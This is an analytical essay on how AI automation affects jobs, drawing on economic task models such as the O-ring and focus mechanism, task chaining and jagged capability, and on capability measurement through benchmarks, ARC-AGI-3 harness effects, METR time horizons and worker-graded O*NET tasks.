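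The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory holds that a product's value depends on every step going well. It is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single worker's job by multiplying the qualities of all its tasks together. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

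Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine then takes over *k* of the tasks at quality θ, where 1 is the quality the worker used to achieve. Each remaining task gets *n*/(*n* − *k*) times as much attention as before, so output changes by a factor of

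θ^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n*−*k*).

In a job with 20 tasks, a machine that is 90% as good as the worker raises output to 2.7 times its old level if it does 19 of them, because the worker can spend all the available time on the last one. If the machine does all 20, output falls to 12% of its old level. To keep output from falling, the machine must be at least 38% as good as the worker if it does one task, 50% if it does ten, 85% if it does 19 and 100% if it does all 20. Automating 95% of this job therefore makes the worker more valuable, and the quality required of the machine rises sharply when it takes over the last task. These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit of focus, since spending twenty times as long on a task seldom makes the result twenty times as good.

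The bottleneck task keeps the job in existence, but the occupation could still shrink. If each of the 20 tasks used to take a twentieth of the day, a worker who now does only one of them could do it for what used to be 20 jobs. Whether employers keep all 20 people depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. Gans discusses lawyers in this position in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Automating document review might give them more time for strategy and attract new clients, or it might leave the profession with less work and fewer lawyers.

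Reliability also creates bottlenecks. A system that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without an error only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To complete all 20 steps 98% of the time, it would need a 99.9% success rate on each one. Improving from 98% to 99.9% per step barely changes an average score, but it determines whether someone has to check the work.

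*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) is about how firms should arrange such sequences. In its model, a person checks only the last output of a chain of AI steps, and the check takes the same effort however long the chain is. Adding a step makes the chain less likely to succeed but saves a separate check. Firms may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because AI already does the steps on either side.

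The organisation of work can change abruptly even when AI improves smoothly. Suppose an AI does 20 steps in a row at no cost, and each step succeeds with probability *p*. If a check finds a failure, the AI redoes every step since the last checkpoint. Checking only at the end takes 1/*p*²⁰ checks on average, while also checking halfway takes 2/*p*¹⁰. The second option takes fewer checks until *p* reaches about 93.3%, when the firm drops the middle checkpoint. At 98%, the firm needs about 1.5 checks per finished product. Demirer and colleagues call this kind of pattern non-monotone: an improvement in AI may have little effect until it makes a longer chain of AI steps worthwhile.

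The position of the difficult steps matters as well as their number. Five unreliable steps at the end of a process leave one long chain before them, while the same five spread through the process break it into short pieces. Demirer and colleagues compared human ratings of what AI could do with records of what people used it for. AI did a smaller share of the work where the suitable steps were scattered, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. For many occupations, they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented.

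In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls AI's bottlenecks "reverse salients", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the single technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. His example is image generation, which held back AI-made slide decks. Models could already summarise a book and plan the slides, but they had to build them by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw a slide with legible text as a single image, the older abilities became useful for presentations too. Because AI companies look for such problems and concentrate on them, Mollick expects "lurches forward" and recommends watching bottlenecks more closely than benchmarks.

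Some bottlenecks would cause delays even if an AI system were equally good at every task. Mollick's example is drug development, where AI may find candidates ten times faster but clinical trials still have to recruit patients and wait for results.

### When users cannot tell where AI is reliable

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how uneven capabilities can create a gap between the share of tasks AI can do and the share it actually does. Users in the model may know how good a system is on average, but not how good it is at the task in front of them.

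Gans compares the system to a bridge over a river. The pylons are things it knows, and the planks between them are guesses, which sag more over longer gaps. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who accepts an average of at most 6 metres should not cross, even though an engineer's report of a 5-metre average makes the bridge look safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

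In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the known points fall on it at random, with an average density λ. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is a sixth of the gap, which gives 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap implies. If *q* is the largest expected error at which the system is still worth using, a user who cannot see the gaps adopts it only when

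1/(3λ) ≤ *q*.

A forecaster who used the average gap would predict adoption at half the density required. If density doubled every year, users would adopt the system a year later than predicted. Higher-stakes tasks have a smaller *q*, so users would adopt the system for those tasks even later.

At the density where a blind user breaks even, Gans's formula implies that a user who knows the local error, and can decline to use the system where it is too high, gets about a third of the benefit of a perfect system. Greater density does not make the gaps more equal if their pattern stays the same. Doubling the number of pylons evenly, for example, turns gaps of 2 and 8 metres into gaps of 1 and 4, and 80% of the distance users travel is still over the longer ones. A developer who added knowledge mainly in the longest gaps, much as companies target reverse salients, would also reduce the unevenness.

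Forecasts of automation can go wrong when firms can't tell which tasks AI will fail. Suppose AI gets 90% of a firm's tasks right, each correct result is worth $1, and each undetected error costs $10. If the firm can't tell the errors apart, it would lose an average of 10 cents per task, so it uses AI for none of them. At 92%, it would gain 12 cents per task, so it uses AI for all of them. A two-point rise in the share of tasks AI can do therefore raises the share it actually does from 0 to 100%. A firm that could identify the bad 10% in advance would have used AI for the other 90% from the start.

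### Does jaggedness favour task fractions?

The task fraction works best as a description of capability over time. The date on which a jagged system can do "60% of these tasks" is clearer than the date of "human-level AI", and one curve can show several definitions of AGI at once. But the fraction depends on choices that a forecaster has to state.

These models must choose how to weight the tasks. An office might spend 60 hours a week on paperwork at $20 an hour and 40 hours on negotiation at $60. AI that can do all the paperwork can do 60% of the work by hours but only a third by pay. If the weights follow current prices, AI's share by value can fall as the tasks it does become cheaper. Davidson's weights avoid this problem because they are fixed at 2020 values, but they gradually stop matching the actual economy as it changes.

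The list of tasks also changes. If AI can do 90 of 100 tasks and people then take up 20 new ones that it cannot do, the fraction drops to 75% although the system is no worse. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE's list of tasks is static. Jones and Tonetti defend a fixed list by treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks, so that a tractor steered by satellite is another way of tilling the soil. This works well for farming, but it is harder to say which old task "repair the computer" belongs to. They mention that a richer model with new products would be worth exploring. A fixed list seems good enough for measuring what AI can do, but a forecast of employment needs to allow for new work.

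A more serious objection is that tasks are hard to separate. Imas discusses a well-known estimate that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of American workers. The estimate counts a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, even if a person is still needed to do it. Adding up such tasks also assumes that automating one has no effect on the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices built this way overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

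Learning can also link tasks. In the model of *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so people keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds more. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to split up a job. If AI reads scans, a hospital might combine a radiologist's remaining duties with supervision of the software, or split them between two specialists, as Gans suggests. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* finds that smooth technical change mostly shifts the content of jobs gradually, but that reorganisation is abrupt when the number of jobs changes or when machines have standardised interfaces.

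Defenders of task-based models can reply that these models never required tasks to be independent. The output formula already links tasks through σ, and Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, their chains add up to a formula of the same general kind for the whole economy. I think this reply holds for national output, where millions of different workflows average out.

Counting the share of tasks automated is a weaker approach for a single occupation, where job losses can depend on the order of the steps and where in that order the failures occur.

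The share of tasks a system "can do" also depends on the reliability cut-off. Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time on 30 of 100 tasks, 90% of the time on 40 and 60% of the time on the other 30. It can do all 100 at a cut-off of 50%, 70 at 80% and 30 at 98%. The same problem arises with any success rate measured on real job tasks. One remedy would be to publish the task fraction at several cut-offs, much as METR reports time horizons at both 50% and 80% success. The right cut-off would still differ between tasks, since a mistake in a first draft does less harm than one in a prescription.

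A whole-job threshold describes some jobs better than a share of tasks does. Imas's example is long-haul trucking, which employs many of the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks. Other people usually handle loading and logistics, so the job is mostly driving safely. Once a machine can do that reliably, little remains for the driver to focus on. A management consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, and may become more valuable as AI takes over the slides and data analysis. An index that averages over tasks could rank the consultant as more exposed than the driver and so predict job losses in the wrong order.

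The threshold is sharper because firms gain most from automating the last human task in a job. Imas points out that a $10 million investment in automating a task is much more attractive at that point, because the firm then saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that the value of people in complex jobs might keep rising while other firms and AI developers automate 19 of their 20 tasks, and then collapse when an employer pays to automate the last one.

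Thresholds can also appear at the level of whole firms, where people's uneven skills become an advantage. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence combines the two skills with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would be more competent than any individual but less competent than the team. Adding more copies of the AI would not help, because they would all have the same weaknesses.

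Coordination could reverse that result. In the same example, the most productive firm size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* measures how well the firm's members work together. Human specialists, with a *c* of 0.75, do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is 16 or 17, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 there is no limit. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios based on their assumptions, not forecasts. In the model, human employment changes gradually while AI displaces workers inside mixed firms, but it can change suddenly if firms of AI agents outcompete human ones.

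## Controlled tests of hard questions, easy questions and long tasks

The task-based models take the share of tasks AI can do as given, so someone has to measure it. Controlled tests are the most direct way to start, because every system gets the same tasks and a fixed rule defines success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, contains several dozen test results. The table compares a few of them with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

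| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Very difficult mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline subset) | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The scores in the last column don't form a capability profile, even though science and mathematics are at the top and professional work is at the bottom. Percentages such as 97.6% and 41.4% are not on a common scale, because the people who write a test decide how hard it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI then built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, in case earlier exposure to the original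 ones had inflated the score. Astra scored 39.0% on the second version, 61 points lower, although it tested much the same skill.

Scoring rules differ too. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so a system that completed three of the four steps in every task would score 75% rather than 0%. Each figure in the table is the best result at any level of reasoning effort (the amount of computation the model uses before it answers), so the figures may come from different configurations of Astra.

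Even changes in the scores are hard to compare. From Sol to Astra, the gap between FrontierMath and AutomationBench narrowed from 65 percentage points to 56. But the gap widened when measured by the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Sol's odds were 22 times higher on FrontierMath than on AutomationBench, and Astra's were 58 times higher. Both measures are legitimate, so the same four scores can support either answer to whether the profile became smoother between the two models.

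Profiles also differ between models of about the same strength. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath, ten points below Astra, but beat Astra by eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A firm that can choose between models can get a somewhat smoother profile than any single model offers.

### An exam for experts and an exam for everyone

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions from many academic disciplines. The best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. By September 2026, Astra had scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0%, both with access to tools. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 74.2%, also with tools. The highest attainable score may be below 100%, because a correct response is marked wrong when the exam's own answer is wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an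 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, covers things that people find easy. The researchers began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted the mistakes into five broad areas, such as visual perception and basic arithmetic, and assembled 500 trial questions. Many of these required several skills at once, which made it hard to tell what had gone wrong, so the researchers divided the areas into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each.

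Each question had to test only one skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable by a person without special knowledge. A wrong answer from a leading model also had to look absurd beside that model's other achievements. The researchers gave each question four times to a panel of five models from the first half of 2026 and kept it only if there was at least one wrong answer. One of the questions they kept shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

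Of the candidates, 321 passed. The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 skills, grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be consistently right over repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the highest scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. On average, these five models made at least one error in about 19 of the 136 families.

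The need to measure reliability separately is clearest in the weaker models. Kelly and colleagues chart twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All twelve scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when all four tries had to succeed. Whether these models "can do" elementary tasks therefore depends almost entirely on how often they have to succeed. A forecaster who counted one success in four as a pass would put the task fraction on this exam near 1 for all of them.

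The leading models' errors are probably concentrated in a few families of questions. If a model answered each of a family's four questions four times, and each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The top five models averaged 85.8%. Users can work around concentrated errors more easily than scattered ones, because they can avoid a weak spot once they have found it.

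Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, so using more computing power on each question would not raise the capability floor much.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam's error rates don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. A random sample of easy questions would presumably produce fewer errors. They call a task easy if most people can do it, and a person who took the whole exam several times would make some mistakes too. The exam is good evidence that the profile has low points and that most of them involve images, but an employer couldn't use it to estimate how often a worker would encounter one in a day.

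Models score a higher percentage on the First Exam than on the Last, as people would. But most adults could read the colours off the sign and could answer very few of the expert questions, while the best models now get more than half of the expert questions right.

### One model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment how each game works and what its goal is. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says it had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores high by finishing levels in few actions relative to that baseline, so the test measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

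ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, the software that gives a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The second, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories.

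| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved and no extra reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

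OpenAI had already looked into the cause with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. People can solve every game, but the score penalises extra actions.

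Much of the publicity for Astra confused the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement for a single generation.

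The ability to learn these games quickly therefore depends on both the model and the software that manages its memory. Astra's neural network was the same in both columns of the table. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, got a similar effect with another company's model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the official test and 99.95% in the Strands harness.

Which column to use depends on the question. ARC Prize wants a shared, minimal setup for comparing models from different companies, and its researchers believe a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to hand over some work, who has no reason to switch off a system's memory. The choice also affects when this test can be said to show human-level performance. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions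 than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so September 2026 is a reasonable date. Under the standard harness, human-level performance had not yet arrived.

A low point in a capability profile can thus disappear without any change to the model. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. But once a leading model worked out a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Low scores from a minimal setup are best read as lower limits on what a system can do. Better software may not remove every weakness, however. Kelly and colleagues restricted their exam to single exchanges without outside tools so that the results would reflect the models alone. Their results therefore don't show how many of the visual errors a good harness would catch.

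ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in which people have to learn something new.

### Measuring a time horizon

Once scores approach 100%, a test can no longer show which of the strong systems is better. METR's time horizon deals with this by expressing ability as a length of human working time, which has no upper limit.

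METR starts with self-contained tasks that software can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the version used until this autumn. For 29% of them, METR could not get valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

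METR then runs an AI system six times on each task and checks the successes for cheating. The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the system's chance of success *p* to the task's length *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*.

A more capable system has a higher α. The slope β describes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer: each doubling of *t* lowers the left-hand side by β. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left-hand side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). Dividing one by the other gives

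50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.39/β).

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the curve's slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the fit with one slope for all systems predicts results better than METR's original, which gives each system its own. If all systems do share a slope, progress lengthens both horizons by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a large ratio. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took from METR's report. The ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a slope of about 0.56. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend.

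These ratios convert into dates the same way gaps between abilities do. A factor of 5.5 is about 2.5 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, a system that can do two-hour tasks 80% of the time arrives nine months after one that can do them 50% of the time. On the extrapolated curve, 99% reliability arrives nearly two and a half years after 50%. The required reliability can therefore move the date by years, even for the same kind of work and length of task.

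Near its 50% horizon, a model also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people equally long can be trivial or impossible for the same system. A single horizon for each model conceals these differences by averaging over them.

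By early 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

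As a rough extrapolation, if the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 12 hours in February to about 80 hours, or two working weeks, in December 2026. If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is still the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon will be about 15 hours. Because the February figure is uncertain, the 50% horizon in December could be anywhere from 36 to 450 hours.

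### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used tasks that would take people much longer, including more open-ended ones, and estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

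The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought a full understanding would need much more work.

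The evaluation-design result is striking because designing evaluations is ordinary work for AI researchers, and automated AI research is one of the milestones that Toner and others prefer to AGI. A system could write and debug code for days and still need a person to decide which experiment was worth running. However, the human baseline is demanding because METR's researchers design evaluations for a living. Comparing the models with people in general would require knowing how often the same judges find a newcomer's design useful. A count of zero also doesn't show how close the best design came to being useful.

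Unlike the other software tasks, these also have no natural length at which AI begins to fail. A person might score a philosophical argument in a few minutes. A scale that measures difficulty by human time is poorly suited to tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that scale within software. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped the assumption and let the data from 26 AI systems determine the relationship, replacing log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible function of it:

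log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*).

The fitted function *f* rises almost steadily over most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted the outcomes of held-out tasks better than the old ones.

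A horizon in the flat stretch is hard to interpret because difficulty there barely changes with length, so a small gain in skill can move the horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes fell in this stretch, as did GPT-5's 80% horizon. Some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from the choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, and they find human time a good guide to AI difficulty overall. But the relationship may not stay steady for tasks of weeks or months, and they recommend checking it again whenever someone extends the method to longer tasks or new fields.

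Errors in the human timings seem to be a smaller problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

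METR's 2025 comparison of domains is still the main source of time horizons outside software. Computer use, which came far behind in that comparison, has since improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, Astra scored 92.7% against Sol's 76.9%, so the inaccurate clicks that caused many failures in 2025 are probably less common now. We can't tell from OpenAI's results how much of the fiftyfold gap remains. Astra ran for roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, but horizons are measured by how long a person would take. On many job tasks, success also falls more gradually with task length than it does in software, so the 50% and 80% horizons are further apart.

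Forecasters cannot date AGI from time horizons alone. METR (2026) mentions the argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could complete a task of any length that people can. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate eventually reaches any finite length but never becomes infinite. A forecaster must therefore either choose a finite length as the threshold for AGI, such as a month or a year, or assume that the doublings speed up. METR notes that one well-known forecasting model is very sensitive to how quickly they speed up, and that there is little data on this.

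### From test tasks to whole jobs

METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its human testers start each task with little background, like a new employee or a contractor, whereas an experienced employee knows the code, the colleagues and the earlier decisions. That employee might finish in half an hour a task that takes a tester two hours, so a system with a two-hour horizon would match only half an hour of the employee's work.

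The parts of a long task also depend on each other, as in debugging a complex program where every repair exposes a new fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or AI systems could each do one. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A customer-service agent's year is mostly short, separate cases, so a system with a modest time horizon and high reliability might handle much of it. An engineer's year may consist of two or three projects.

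Most human tasks that last for months involve other people, but none of METR's tasks from that period included a conversation with a person over several turns. METR concludes that there is "no right answer" to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, given the usual feedback from a manager. The lack of interaction in these tasks is a serious gap for predictions about drop-in remote workers, since asking for missing information and responding to a change of plan are central to most remote jobs.

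Automatic grading also limits the tests. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. A program can pass every automatic check and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use. AI is also easier to train on tasks that are easy to check, so automatically graded tests probably overrepresent the work it does best. The gap between benchmark results and real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those measured on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

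These results can't be added up to a task fraction, because that would require a sample of the tasks people are paid for, weighted by hours or pay. Kelly and colleagues chose questions for the absurdity of the errors, and *Humanity's Last Exam* uses questions chosen for difficulty. A test called GDPval comes closer, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave no GDPval score.

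## Job tasks graded by workers and clients

Automatic grading favours work that software can check. To cover other kinds of work, researchers have asked people who do a job, or who might pay for it, to judge AI output. The consulting experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is an influential early example. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the experiment's design and results.

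The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some did 18 subtasks in inventing and launching a product. Others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, because the right answer depended on combining information from a spreadsheet and interviews.

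On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. In a commentary on the study, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns against mistaking polished output for sound reasoning.

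The experiment no longer shows which tasks AI can do. GPT-4 answered questions in a chat window, whereas current systems open files, run calculations and revise their own work for hours. AI tests now routinely include requests with spreadsheets and documents attached, and leading models often handle them as well as professionals do. The experiment also measured people using AI, while most later studies have graded work the AI did alone.

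### A survey of 6,648 tasks

The broadest of these studies is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. Experienced workers graded AI answers to 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

The study began with 18,786 tasks and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The study had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the examples in at most 700 words.

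The researchers recruited raters through an online survey platform and required them to have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater first confirmed that an example was realistic and then graded five answers, without being told that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for instance because raters had failed attention checks or given implausible times. The final set contains 60,845 ratings.

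Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would regard it. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant the manager could use it without changes, an 8 meant it also matched the work of an average worker, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

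### Crashing waves and rising tides

The study's title refers to two ways AI might take over work. In a crashing wave, AI almost always succeeds at tasks up to a certain length and almost always fails at longer ones. A small improvement then moves a range of tasks from failure to success, and the people who do them get little warning. In a rising tide, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an improvement makes AI slightly more successful at tasks of every length.

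The difference lies in the slope of the curve that relates success to task length. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the same type that METR uses for its time horizons. If *p* is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, and *T* is the time a person would need in minutes, their result is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*.

Each tenfold increase in *T* lowers the left-hand side by 0.27, which would reduce the average success rate of 60% by about 6.6 percentage points. The formula gives a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task, 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a 100-hour task. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress on these tasks is a "rising tide".

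Comparing older and newer models supports that conclusion. The slope was −0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025, so the newer models were better by about the same amount at every task length. Large models, by contrast, beat small ones by more on short tasks than on long ones.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. This is equivalent to the time horizon doubling every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's 3.6 months. But when the success rate barely changes with task length, a small rise in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

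The two slopes imply very different timelines for someone whose task AI is learning to do. At the pace in the MIT survey, the left-hand side of the formula rises by about 0.36 a year, so AI would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% success on a task. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks imply a slope of about 0.56 for each doubling of task length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same improvement would take a little over two years.

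Slow change would give workers and governments time to prepare. But Mertens and colleagues point out that people could not protect themselves for long by moving to other text-based tasks, because AI would be improving at those too.

### Why the curve is flatter than METR's

When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. With that slope, making a task ten times longer would cut a 60% success rate to 34%.

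They ruled out several simple explanations. METR's collection includes tasks that take only seconds, but its slope was still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but they would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the whole difference. Pooling 41 models of different strengths did not cause the difference either, since the curves for individual models were, with few exceptions, no steeper. Subject matter doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, since the slope was only −0.29 in computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's software tasks.

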